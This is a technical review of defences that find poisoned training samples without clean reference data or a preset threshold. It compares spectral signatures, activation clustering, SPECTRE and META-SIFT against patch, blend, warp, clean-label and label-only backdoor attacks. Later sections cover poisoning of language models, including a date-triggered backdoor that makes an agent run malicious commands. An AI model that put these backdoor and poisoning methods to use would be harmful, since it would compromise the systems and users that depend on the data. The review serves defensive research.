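# Finding poisoned training samples without clean reference data or a hand-set threshold

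## The task, the attacks and the two constraints

Data poisoning means tampering with a machine-learning model's training data to change how the trained model behaves. In a backdoor attack, the model behaves normally until an input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger, and then gives the output the attacker chose. Any dataset that strangers helped build carries this risk, such as images from the open web, labels from crowd workers or recordings uploaded by volunteers.

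One defense is to split the dataset into a clean part and a poisoned part. A defender who has some trusted samples can compare the rest against them. A defender who knows that 5% of the data is poisoned can rank all samples by suspicion and remove the top 5%. Often the defender has no trusted samples and doesn't know the poisoned fraction. Methods for that case rely on an assumption instead, and their accuracy depends on how well it holds.

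### How poisoned samples plant a backdoor

The standard example of a backdoor attack uses traffic signs. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) added altered copies of stop-sign images to a dataset of 8,612 images of US signs. Each copy had a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note on the sign and the label "speed limit". The detector trained on this dataset classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed limits. Its average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a detector without the backdoor. They also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the detector classified it as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

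The attack works because training adjusts a model's parameters to lower a loss, usually the cross-entropy loss. For an input x with label y, this is −log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability the model gives to that label. The loss is near zero when the model confidently predicts the label, and about 4.6 when it gives the label a probability of 1%. A stickered stop sign labelled "speed limit" starts out with a high loss because everything else in the picture indicates "stop". The sticker is the only thing that the mislabelled pictures share and the others lack, so a model can remove that loss by learning that a sticker means "speed limit", with almost no increase in loss on other pictures. The model still passes an ordinary accuracy test because the test pictures contain no stickers.

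A backdoored model therefore needs two measurements. Clean accuracy is its accuracy on test inputs without a trigger. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs that it assigns to the attacker's target class, excluding inputs that already belong to that class. A model without a backdoor can also have a nonzero ASR, because models confuse similar classes. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, trained a network on entirely clean labels and found that it still classified 6.1% of triggered dogs as cats, but only 0.1% of triggered trucks as deer. Depending on the classes, an ASR of 6% after a defence may mean that the backdoor is gone or that much of it remains.

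### The attacks that recur

Gu and colleagues' attacker also ran the training. Most work on splitting datasets assumes a weaker attacker who can only change the data, but such an attacker can still succeed. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) added around 50 samples to a face-recognition dataset of some 600,000 images and got an ASR above 90%. Some of their triggers were pairs of glasses, and another was a second picture faintly overlaid on the whole image, which needed 115 samples to pass 80% ASR. Later papers call the overlay attack Blend and call any small-patch attack BadNets.

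In *WaNet*, Nguyen and Tran (2021) used a slight, smooth distortion of the image's geometry as the trigger, without adding anything to the image. People asked to tell triggered images from clean ones got 28.0% of the warped set wrong, compared with 7.4% for patches and 5.7% for blends. The attacker also controlled training and used a special training mode, because a network trained in the ordinary way tended to learn pixel-level artefacts instead of the warp. Pal, Yao and colleagues (2024) drop that mode and poison only the data in *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled*, whose method and terms recur below. The detection results "against WaNet" in their tables are therefore for a simplified version of the attack.

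In their basic form, patch, blend and warp attacks all give the poisoned images a wrong label, which makes them conspicuous. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) hid 100 patched images in a training set of 50,000, trained a classifier on 1,024 images known to be clean, and ranked the training set by that classifier's loss. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisoned ones. An attacker who expects inspection may therefore use a clean-label attack, which leaves the labels correct. Adding the patch to correctly labelled images of the target class hardly works. Even at a poisoning rate of 25%, only one class exceeded an attack success rate (ASR) of 50%, because a network can learn to recognise a bird without relying on the patch. Turner and colleagues got their attack to work by making the poisoned images harder for the network to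 recognise while keeping them plausible to a human. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) reports that clean-label attacks generally need a higher poison fraction (the share of the training set that is poisoned) and reach a lower ASR.

Label-only attacks change labels and leave every image as it was. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) considers crowd-sourced annotation, where a group of colluding workers controls some of the labels but none of the images. Its attack, FLIP, changed 2% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. The trained model reached an ASR of 99.4% and lost 1.8 points of clean accuracy. Since no training image contains the trigger, a detector that looks for traces of a trigger in the images can't find the poisoned samples.

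### What the defender has, and three things to want

The defender receives $N$ samples, each an input $x_i$ with a label $y_i$. Let $w_i$ be 1 if the attacker altered sample $i$ and 0 if not, so the poison fraction is $\gamma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i w_i$. The defender does not know the $w_i$, $\gamma$, the trigger or the target class, but has full control of training and may train any number of models on the suspect data solely to examine it.

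Pal and colleagues assume in this set-up that some poison is present, while in Dey and Islam's version the defender has no sign that anyone attacked the dataset. The difference matters because a method that always splits the dataset in two will throw away good data when there is no poison.

What the defender wants from the data can be any of three things, and papers in this field do not always keep them apart.

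The most demanding task is to identify all the poisoned samples. A detector usually gives each sample a score and flags those beyond a threshold. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of poisoned samples that it flags, its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean samples that it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged samples that are poisoned. If 5,000 of 50,000 samples are poisoned, a detector with a TPR of 0.98 and an FPR of 0.10 flags 4,900 poisoned samples and 4,500 clean ones, so its precision is 52%. If the attacker poisons only 150 samples, the same detector, with the same two rates, flags 147 poisoned samples and 4,985 clean ones, and its precision drops below 3%. Removing the flagged samples can therefore discard many clean samples for each poisoned one, even when the FPR looks small.

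To compare scores without picking a threshold, researchers move the threshold through all its values, plot TPR against FPR and take the area under the curve (AUROC). The AUROC equals the probability that a random poisoned sample is scored as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. A high AUROC means that a good threshold exists, but the defender still has to find it.

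Extracting some samples that are surely clean is easier than finding all the poisoned ones, because the defender can skip every doubtful case. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) set themselves the easier task in *META-SIFT* because many other defences need a small trusted set to start from, often less than 1% of the data. The clean selection has to be very precise, as they found that a single poisoned image in the trusted set was enough to disable one detector. Pal and colleagues give the example of a dataset with 45,000 clean and 5,000 poisoned samples. A randomly drawn sample from it is clean nine times out of ten, and a defender who needs 4,500 clean samples can take the most ordinary-looking ones and ignore the rest, whereas a defender who needs to find all 5,000 poisoned samples has to judge the doubtful cases too.

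A defender may also just want a safe model, which does not require classifying every sample correctly. Some training procedures sort the data roughly, with many mistakes, and still aim to suppress the backdoor. The right measures for this goal are the final model's ASR and clean accuracy, and detection scores are a poor substitute. Dey and Islam compared their own audit of flipped labels with Confident Learning, an established method for finding label errors. Confident Learning had the higher AUROC on two of the four class pairs they attacked, yet in the dog-to-cat attack, the model trained on the samples it kept had 2.6 times the ASR of the model trained on the samples their audit kept.

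### No clean data, no hand-set threshold

Pal and colleagues aim for full identification under two conditions they call P1 and P2. P1, "Free of Clean Data", means that the user has no additional clean samples before training starts. P2, "Free of Detection Threshold", means that the user does not have to choose the score at which a sample counts as poisoned.

Pal and colleagues justify P1 mainly with the example of a system that screens children for autism from home videos. Parents film their child and upload the recording to a portal, so anyone could submit a doctored one. To be sure that a video is genuine, someone would have to supervise the filming and the upload. Parents may refuse, and a child may behave differently when observed, so the video may not show the child's usual behavior. Pal and colleagues call clean data in such cases very hard or impossible to get. "Impossible" seems too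 strong, since a clinic could film a few dozen consenting families itself, though its recordings would differ from home videos in ways unrelated to poisoning. They also argue that some companies buy machine learning as a service and expect the provider to handle security, so these companies may be unwilling to collect clean data.

As for P2, the right threshold depends on the poison fraction, the type of attack and the dataset, and the defender knows at most the dataset. Suppose a simple rule deletes the most suspicious 10% of 50,000 samples. If the attacker poisoned 150 samples, at least 4,850 of the 5,000 deleted samples are clean. If the attacker poisoned 10,000, at least half the poison remains, even with a perfect ranking. Several older detectors use a rule of this kind, based on an assumed upper bound on the poison fraction.

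The two conditions are hard to meet together, because clean data is what one would normally use to set a threshold. Of the twelve earlier methods in Pal and colleagues' comparison, eight need a hand-set threshold but no clean data, three need clean data but no hand-set threshold, and one needs both. P2 still allows a threshold, as long as the user doesn't have to set it. Pal and colleagues' own method flags every sample that scores above zero, a value fixed by the way the score is constructed. Whether zero is the right cutoff depends on that construction and has to be tested, as with any other threshold.

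### Bi-level optimisation on six photographs

Several of the methods find their split by bi-level optimisation. This is an optimisation problem with another one inside it: to judge any choice at the outer level, one must first solve an inner problem that depends on that choice. Zeng and colleagues use it as follows. Choose a split, train a model on one part, and measure its loss on the other. Poisoned data differs from clean data, so a model that has seen only clean samples should do badly on poisoned ones, and the best split is the one with the highest loss. If S is the suspected part and $\ell$ the loss, the problem is

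$$\max_{S}\ \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\ell(\theta^*(S);x_i,y_i)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*(S)=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{i\notin S}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i).$$

Six photographs of stop signs are enough to show how it works. Four are labelled "stop", and the other two have a sticker and are labelled "speed limit". A very simple model ignores the pixels and learns only how common each label is. It adds one imaginary example of each label to its counts so that no probability is zero. After training on four "stop" labels, it gives "stop" a probability of 5/6 and "speed limit" 1/6. There are 15 ways to hold out two photographs as the suspected part.

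| Suspected pair | Number of such splits | Labels left for training | Average loss on the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| both poisoned | 1 | 4 "stop" | 1.79 |
| one poisoned, one clean | 8 | 3 "stop", 1 "speed limit" | 0.75 |
| both clean | 6 | 2 "stop", 2 "speed limit" | 0.69 |

The correct split clearly has the highest loss. If one poisoned photograph is in the training part, the model predicts the other better, and the loss drops by more than half. The drop would be larger with a real network, which could learn the sticker from that one example.

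The table assumes that the defender knows to hold out two photographs. Without that knowledge there are 62 possible splits, and the correct one still has the highest average loss. The runner-up, at 1.39, is its mirror image, which uses the two poisoned photographs for training and treats the four clean ones as suspect. Its loss is lower only because training on two examples gives less confident predictions than training on four. With three of each, the two splits would tie, and if the outer level summed the losses instead of averaging them, the mirror image would score higher. The loss can show where the data divides, but identifying the clean side depends on the assumption that most of the data is clean and on how the designer wrote the objective.

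Trying every split of a real dataset is infeasible, because the number of possible splits for 50,000 samples has more than 15,000 digits and each split would need its own training run. Zeng and colleagues instead give every sample a weight between 0 and 1 and adjust the weights gradually. Pal and colleagues alternate between the two levels, and at the inner level they fit a mask over the image's pixels to expose the suspected samples. This report uses the term hierarchical splitting for that form, in which the outer level assigns the samples and the inner level fits whatever best exposes the suspected part.

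## Spectral signatures, activation clustering and SPECTRE: thresholds that depend on the poison fraction

Spectral signatures and activation clustering, both from 2018, look for poisoned samples without clean reference data. Each trains a network on the whole suspect dataset, including the poisoned samples, and then examines the network's features, the list of numbers that one of its late layers computes for each image. The network labels both a stickered stop sign and a real speed-limit sign as speed limits, but it relies on the sticker for the first, so their features should differ. Latent separability is the assumption that poisoned and clean samples form distinct groups in a trained network's features. Both detectors and SPECTRE, a successor from 2021, rely on this assumption instead of clean data, but all three still require the user to choose a number.

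### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, treat each label separately. Suppose $n$ images carry the label "bird", and the network computes a feature vector $h_i$ for image $i$. The method subtracts the class average $\bar h$ from every vector and stacks the results as the rows of a matrix. The top right singular vector $v$ of that matrix is the direction in which the features of the class vary most. Each image then gets the score

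$$\tau_i = \big((h_i-\bar h)\cdot v\big)^2,$$

which is high if the image lies far from the class average along that direction, on either side.

To see why this direction should have anything to do with poison, let $\rho$ be the poisoned share of the class and $\Delta$ the difference between the average clean and the average poisoned feature vector. The covariance of the class is

$$\Sigma=(1-\rho)\,\Sigma_{\text{clean}}+\rho\,\Sigma_{\text{poison}}+\rho(1-\rho)\,\Delta\Delta^{\top}.$$

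The last term is extra variance along the line between the clean and poisoned averages. If it is large enough, $v$ points roughly along that line. The class average is $\rho|\Delta|$ from the clean average and $(1-\rho)|\Delta|$ from the poisoned one, so when 5% of the class is poisoned, the poisoned average is 19 times as far from the class average as the clean average is.

Tran and colleagues prove that a good threshold exists if $|\Delta|^2 \ge 6\sigma^2/\rho$, where $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of either group in any direction. This condition requires a gap $|\Delta|$ of about 7.7σ when 10% of the class is poisoned and 24.5σ when 1% is. The constants are loose, but rarer poison needs a wider gap.

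The theorem doesn't give the threshold, so the user sets it by supplying an upper bound $b$ on the number of poisoned images. The method deletes the $1.5b$ highest-scoring images from every class, because the attacker's target class is unknown, then trains a new network on the rest.

In the main experiments, Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 altered images to one CIFAR-10 class of 5,000 images. The deletion step removed all the poisoned images in nine of 16 runs. In the worst run it left 57 of 250, but retraining reduced the attack success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. Clean accuracy stayed between 92% and 93%. The procedure failed on raw pixels, so it needs the network's learned features.

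These runs used the true number of poisoned images as the bound. An example with 50,000 images in ten classes of 5,000, with 200 poisoned images in one class, illustrates the effect of a wrong bound.

| Assumed bound | Deleted per class | Deleted in total | Clean images deleted (at least) | Poisoned images left (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (right) | 300 | 3,000 | 2,800 | 0 |
| 2,000 (ten times too high) | 3,000 | 30,000 | 29,800 | 0 |
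| 20 (ten times too low) | 30 | 300 | 270 | 170 |

The last two columns assume a perfect ranking, so real results can only be worse. Even with the right bound, the method deletes 14 clean images for every poisoned one, mostly from classes the attacker did not tamper with. If the bound is ten times too high, the method deletes 60% of the dataset. If it is ten times too low, 170 poisoned images remain, which may well be enough for a working backdoor, since 125 gave an ASR of 63% in a later test on the same dataset.

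Researchers still use and tune the method. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), for example, applies it to models trained on program code.

### Activation clustering

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) also work label by label, but look for two groups instead of one direction. They take the features from the last hidden layer, compress them to ten dimensions and run k-means with k = 2, which divides the points into two clusters so that each point is close to the centre of its own cluster.

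Activation clustering separated poisoned from clean samples with 99.97% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, when 10% of the data was poisoned. Clustering the raw pixels gave 58.6%. Activation clustering also worked on film reviews, where the trigger was a made-up signature at the end of the text.

However, k-means returns two clusters for any class, poisoned or not, so the defender needs a second test to decide whether one of them is poisoned. Chen and colleagues propose three such tests.

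The activation clustering test that needs the least computation compares cluster sizes. If the defender believes that an attacker can poison at most a share $p$ of a class, any cluster that holds less than that share is suspect. Clean classes tended to split roughly in half, but two of the ten compared split 70/30. One poisoned class, of traffic warning signs, split 71/29. $p$ would have to lie between 29% and 30% to flag the poisoned class but neither of those two clean classes.

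The silhouette score measures how distinct the clusters are. For each point, let $a$ be its average distance to its own cluster and $c$ its average distance to the other one. The point's silhouette is $(c-a)/\max(a,c)$, and the score is the average over all points. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, ideally set with clean data. But the poisoned warning signs scored 0.09 and several clean classes scored 0.11, so no single threshold gets every class right. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), which studies triggers that happen to work on models nobody attacked, found a similar overlap, with many sets of purely clean images scoring higher than sets that included images with triggers.

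The third test is slower but much better. The defender removes a suspect cluster, trains a new model without it, and uses that model to classify the removed samples. If more of them get their given label than any other label, the cluster is probably clean. If most are assigned to another class, the cluster is probably poisoned, and that class is where the attacker took the images from. The ratio of samples that got their given label to samples that got the most common other label was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.54 for clean ones, so the default threshold of 1 worked in every case.

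That default is close to a built-in threshold and needs no estimate of the poison fraction, but it assumes that the poisoned samples have wrong labels. In a clean-label attack, a patched image of a bird is correctly labeled "bird", so a model trained without it may well classify it as "bird", and the test would then clear the poisoned cluster. The test is also useless when k-means does not separate the poisoned samples from the clean ones, which is often the case with harder images.

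### SPECTRE

Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found in *SPECTRE* that spectral signatures and activation clustering both miss small attacks that still work. They added images with a one-pixel trigger to a CIFAR-10 class and gave each detector the true number of poisoned images. For activation clustering, they also specified which of the two clusters held more poison. The table gives the number of poisoned images each detector removed and the attack success rate (ASR) after retraining.

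| Poisoned images | ASR, no defence | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94% | 471 removed, 0.4% | 375 removed, 82% | 500 removed, 0% |
| 250 | 89% | 103 removed, 88% | 54 removed, 90% | 249 removed, 0.1% |
| 125 | 63% | 0 removed, 83% | 11 removed, 84% | 122 removed, 0% |
| 62 | 33% | 0 removed, 52% | 2 removed, 30% | 59 removed, 0% |

With 125 poisoned images, spectral signatures deleted only clean images, so the poison became a larger share of the class and the attack success rate rose.

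These misses happen because clean images vary a lot in some directions. If the poison differs from the clean data in a direction where the clean images hardly vary, the direction of greatest variance is a different one. SPECTRE corrects for this by whitening, which rescales the features so that the clean images have the same variance in every direction. Extra variance in any direction then probably comes from the poison.

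Whitening requires the mean and covariance of the clean images, which the defender doesn't have. SPECTRE estimates them with robust statistics, repeatedly discarding points so extreme that a Gaussian distribution would hardly ever produce them. The guarantee behind this step assumes clean features follow a Gaussian distribution. The procedure takes the poisoned share as an input and needs far more samples than dimensions. Hayase and colleagues had 4,096 features and only about 5,000 images per class, so they first projected the features onto $k$ dimensions.

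With the estimates $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\Sigma$, the whitened features are $\tilde h_i=\hat\Sigma^{-1/2}(h_i-\hat\mu)$. Let $\tilde\Sigma$ be the average of $\tilde h_i\tilde h_i^\top$ over the class, which is close to the identity matrix $I$ if all images are clean. SPECTRE then computes the quantum entropy (QUE) score

$$\tau_i=\frac{\tilde h_i^{\top}Q\,\tilde h_i}{\operatorname{Tr}(Q)},\qquad Q=\exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma-I)}{\|\tilde\Sigma\|_2-1}\right).$$

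The matrix $Q$ gives more weight to directions with more excess variance, and $\alpha$ controls how much more. At $\alpha=0$, all directions count equally, and the score is the squared length of $\tilde h_i$ divided by $k$. As $\alpha$ approaches infinity, only the top direction counts, as in spectral signatures. Dong, Hopkins and Li introduced the score in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019) to catch outliers that do not all lie in the same direction. Hayase and colleagues use $\alpha=4$ throughout. In one test with 500 poisoned images, that setting removed all of them, while using only the top direction left 118.

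SPECTRE chooses $k$ and the target class automatically. For each combination, it deletes the highest-scoring images and whitens the class again using the images that remain. It then picks the combination with the highest average score. This found the right class in every attack with an attack success rate above 33%.

SPECTRE still deletes 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned images, but only from the class it picked. In the example with 200 poisoned images, it deletes 300 images if the assumed number is right, 3,000 of the class's 5,000 if it is ten times too high, and 30 if it is ten times too low. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) calculates that, under ideal conditions, an assumed poison fraction of α leads the rule to remove between 0.5α and 1.5α of the clean data, depending on how much poison it catches. Hayase and colleagues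 report that SPECTRE's performance is not sensitive to the factor 1.5.

SPECTRE also fails on some pairs of classes. Against a variant of the pixel attack that leaves a weaker trace, it removed one of 125 poisoned dog images labelled "cat". The ASR after retraining was 67%, compared with 53% without a defence. Hayase and colleagues suspect that in such cases the network merges the clean and poisoned features before the layer that SPECTRE examines.

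### Nothing poisoned, or half a class

If none of the 50,000 images is poisoned and the assumed bound is 200, spectral signatures still removes 3,000 of them. SPECTRE removes 300, because it takes images from the class with the highest average score, and there is always such a class. A modest loss may hardly affect overall accuracy, but the removed images are the most unusual in their class and may be rare cases the model needs. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) objected that the experiments did not test whether benign outliers would fool the method.

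A rule that can return "no poison" needs a test that a clean class will fail, but the test can wrongly flag a clean class or miss a poisoned one. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) gives an example of each error. Its detector averages each image's spectral-score rank within its class with a 0-or-1 flag from activation clustering. Because k-means splits every class into two clusters, even a clean one, the detector flags the smaller cluster only if it holds at most 35% of the class.

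On clean CIFAR-10 data, three of five training runs flagged nothing. The other two, which differed only in their random seed, flagged 1,731 and 1,499 images (3.5% and 3.0% of the dataset). Tamang has no explanation. The counts would fit a single clean class splitting unevenly in each run. Each class has 5,000 images, so the flagged images would make up 34.6% of the class in one run, just under the guard, and 30% in the other. Chen and colleagues saw clean classes split 70/30, which makes this plausible, but Tamang does not report which classes the flagged images came from.

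The clustering step failed in the opposite way when Tamang poisoned 10% of the dataset. The attack moved 5,000 images from other classes into one class that already had 5,000, so half of that class was poison. The clustering step flagged none of the 50,000 images in any of the five runs, while the backdoor had an ASR of 97.2%. K-means probably split the class roughly in half and the guard excluded both halves as too large, though Tamang did not inspect the clusters. On a set of chest X-rays with the same poison fraction, only 28% of the target class was poisoned, and clustering with the same guard flagged at least 466 of the 471 poisoned images, with no false alarms.

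The spectral score, which doesn't use the guard, failed on the same CIFAR-10 data.

| Poison fraction | Poisoned share of the target class | Highest possible AUROC | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| 5% | 33% | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.78 | 0.55 |

The third column is the maximum possible AUROC, calculated from Tamang's set-up. Images are ranked within their class, so the top images of every clean class rank as high as the poisoned ones, and even a perfect ranking of the target class gives an AUROC below 1. The measured AUROC is close to the maximum at 1% and 5% poison but falls almost to chance at 10%.

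Tamang doesn't explain the drop, but it may come from the geometry of spectral signatures. The clean group lies $\rho|\Delta|$ from the class average and the poisoned group lies $(1-\rho)|\Delta|$ from it. At $\rho=1/2$ these distances are equal, and squaring the score removes the difference in direction, so the two groups could get the same scores even if they were perfectly separate in feature space. Splitting the stop-sign photographs evenly produced the same kind of tie.

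### Why the poison fraction is hard to guess

Recent experiments suggest that poisoning a language model takes a roughly constant number of samples rather than a fixed share of the dataset, so a defender may not be able to set one bound on the poison fraction for datasets of all sizes. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on 6 to 260 billion tokens. About 250 poisoned documents compromised all of the models to a similar degree, although the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset.

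*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. The paper describes 161 training runs that fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, to run commands on a user's computer. The poisoned examples trained a backdoor that adds a malicious command when the system date reaches a certain year. The runs used 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones, and the backdoor counted as installed if its ASR reached 90%. It never installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half the data, but often did with about 1,000 or more. Grouping the runs by poison fraction showed no steady trend.

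If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents, the poison fraction it needs varies with the size of the dataset. For example, if 250 poisoned documents are enough, they make up 0.025% of a million documents but only 0.00025% of a hundred million. A percentage threshold that suits the smaller dataset is a hundred times too high for the larger one.

Setting the bound as a count, as Tran and colleagues do, avoids that error, but the defender still has to know the count. It differs widely between attacks, from about 50 images for the face-recognition backdoor of 2017 to 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments and at least 750 examples in Pallakonda and colleagues'. Near the boundary, chance also affects whether the attack succeeds. In four runs with the same data and different random seeds, the ASR ranged from 23% to 99.7%. The 1.5 rule also requires a maximum,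 but these figures are minimums, and an attacker who needs 250 samples can add 5,000.

Pallakonda and colleagues found one rough upper limit on the poison fraction. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the installed backdoors also fired on more than 2% of prompts without the trigger, which makes them easier to notice. An attacker who wants to stay hidden would therefore keep the poison to at most half of the data. This limit is too loose to use as the bound in the 1.5 rule, because the rule would then delete at least three quarters of the dataset.

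These detectors would still depend on latent separability even if the defender knew the exact number of poisoned samples, and Qi, Xie and colleagues showed in *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) that an attacker can suppress it. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that finding poisoned samples is ill-defined without some assumption about the data or the attack, so a detector that doesn't assume latent separability must assume something else.

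## META-SIFT: extracting a trusted subset from the poisoned data

META-SIFT, which Zeng and colleagues published in 2022 and revised in 2023, aims to extract a small clean set that other defences can use as reference data. It relies on most samples being clean and on a model trained only on clean samples performing badly on the poisoned ones, rather than on latent separability.

### How little poison spoils a reference set

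Zeng and colleagues tested how clean a reference set has to be by running five defences that need one, first with a clean set and then with a set that contained some poisoned samples.

| Defence | Purpose | Poison in the reference set | Measure | Clean set | Contaminated set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | find poisoned images | 1 in 100 | share of poison found | 99.95% | 3.11% |
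| MNTD | recognise backdoored models | 10 in 1,000 | AUROC | 0.999 | 0.628 |
| Neural Cleanse | remove a backdoor from a model | 30 in 1,000 | ASR | 18.83% | 62.67% |
| I-BAU | remove a backdoor from a model | 8 in 1,000 | ASR | 12.58% | 81.82% |
| MW-Net | train despite wrong labels | 20 in 100 | clean accuracy | 91.18% | 81.84% |

The frequency detector found far less than the 50% that random guessing would. It learns what clean images look like from the reference set, so a single image with the trigger in that set probably caused it to treat the trigger as normal.

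Neural Cleanse and I-BAU both reconstruct a trigger, put it on some reference images and retrain the model on them with the correct labels, so that the model unlearns the backdoor. A poisoned reference image has the real trigger and the attacker's label, so retraining on it teaches the model the backdoor again. I-BAU puts its trigger on fewer images than Neural Cleanse does, and Zeng and colleagues think this is why eight poisoned images were enough to defeat I-BAU.

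The META-SIFT abstract claims that less than 1% of poison makes the defences deteriorate dramatically. The table supports this only for I-BAU, the one defence tested below 1%. MW-Net performed fairly well. With 20 wrong labels in 100, it was still more accurate than training without a defence, which reached 70.0%. The four backdoor cases also used only one attack, BadNets.

Even so, a defender can't simply draw a reference set at random. If 1% of the dataset is poisoned, 100 random images are all clean only 37% of the time. At 5% poison, the chance is 0.6%.

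### Inspectors and older scores

An alternative is to have people check the images. Zeng and colleagues tested this with 48 inspectors from three data-labelling companies. They used 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, one set for each of 16 attacks, with 100 poisoned images in each. Three inspectors checked each set, judging whether each image was clean and its label fitted.

| What the attack changes | Number of attacks | Poisoned images missed | Poison left among the images passed as clean |
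|---|---|---|---|
| label only | 1 | 8.3% | 1.0% |
| image and label | 10 | 10.8% | 1.3% |
| image only | 5 | over 86% | about 9.5% |

The last column is calculated from the miss rates and the 9.1% of clean images that the inspectors wrongly rejected. When the labels are wrong, inspection reduces the poison from 10% to about 1%, which is still enough to make the frequency detector and I-BAU fail. When the attack leaves the labels correct, inspection barely reduces the poison. People might do better with larger images, since those in CIFAR-10 are only 32 pixels wide.

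Existing scores did no better overall. Zeng and colleagues tested five, including spectral signatures, by keeping the least suspicious images of each class. One score is based on the assumption that a network learns poisoned samples unusually fast, so samples with a high loss early in training are treated as clean. This is reasonable for many backdoors but wrong for mislabelled images, which are hard to learn. When 20% of the labels were random, about 90% of the images selected as clean by this score had a wrong label.

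### The full bi-level problem

META-SIFT searches for the split with the highest loss class by class. Let $D_k$ be the samples with label $k$, $B_k$ the ones among them that go into the training part, and $\theta^*(B)$ the model trained on that part. The problem is

$$\max_{B}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K}\ \sum_{i\in D_k\setminus B_k}\ell(\theta^*(B);x_i,y_i),$$

subject to two constraints:

$$|B_1|=\dots=|B_K|\qquad\text{and}\qquad |B_1|+\dots+|B_K|\ \ge\ (1-\varepsilon)N.$$

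Here $\varepsilon$ is an upper bound on the poison fraction. Zeng and colleagues set it to 0.5, so they assume only that clean samples are in the majority.

Because the outer level adds up the losses instead of averaging them, holding out the four clean stop-sign photographs and training on the two poisoned ones gives a total of 5.55, higher than the 3.58 for the correct split, which does the reverse. The second constraint excludes the higher-scoring split because it leaves only two of the six photographs for training. Among the remaining splits, the correct one has the highest total, slightly above the 3.44 for holding out both poisoned photographs and one clean one.

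The first constraint is to take the same number of samples from each class. Without it, the optimiser could hold out every truck in CIFAR-10, and a model that has never seen the label "truck" would have a very high loss on those images even though nothing is wrong with them. The constraint requires every class to have enough clean samples. The six photographs don't meet this requirement, because every "speed limit" label among them is poisoned. When classes differ in size, META-SIFT selects in proportion to class size instead.

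### From an impossible search to two passes through the data

META-SIFT's weight $v_i$ for each sample measures, from 0 to 1, how far the sample belongs in the training part. With these weights, the problem becomes

$$\max_{v}\ \sum_{i}(1-v_i)\,\ell(\theta^*(v);x_i,y_i)\quad\text{where}\quad\theta^*(v)=\arg\min_\theta\sum_i v_i\,\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i).$$

Because the weights vary continuously, gradients can adjust them. Adjusting 50,000 separate weights would be slow, so a small network with 100 nodes calculates them. It takes a sample's current loss and returns the weight, $v_i=S(\ell_i;\psi)$, where $\psi$ denotes the network's parameters. Samples with the same loss therefore get the same weight, and the network learns how much weight to give each level of loss.

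This version no longer enforces the two constraints. The method approximates the majority rule by starting with nearly all weights close to 1 and stopping early, before many of them fall. It balances the classes at the end by taking the same number of top-weighted samples from each.

The inner problem would normally require training a model to completion after every change to the weights. META-SIFT replaces that with a single training step. It first trains the classifier for one pass over all the data, with every weight at 1. Then it goes through the data once more, and for each batch it does the following:

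1. It takes a trial step, updating a copy of the classifier on the weighted batch.
2. It selects which of the classifier's last few layers to use in the next calculation, which saves time.
3. It measures the loss of the updated copy on the low-weight samples, works out how that loss depends on $\psi$ and adjusts $\psi$.
4. It updates the actual classifier with the new weights.

The third step is where the two levels meet. A change in $\psi$ changes the weights, which changes the trial step, which changes the loss on the samples held back. (As printed, the formula for this step lowers that loss, although the problem asks for its maximum. This is probably a slip in one of the signs.)

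The result of one run depends a lot on chance, so the method repeats the procedure five times with different random seeds. Each run trains a classifier and a weight network, a pair that Zeng and colleagues call a Sifter. Each Sifter then scores its own copy of the dataset, in which every image has been randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred. An image's final weight is the average of its weights across the five copies. Zeng and colleagues reason that a clean image keeps its high weight when it is slightly altered, while the weight of a poisoned one is likely to fluctuate.

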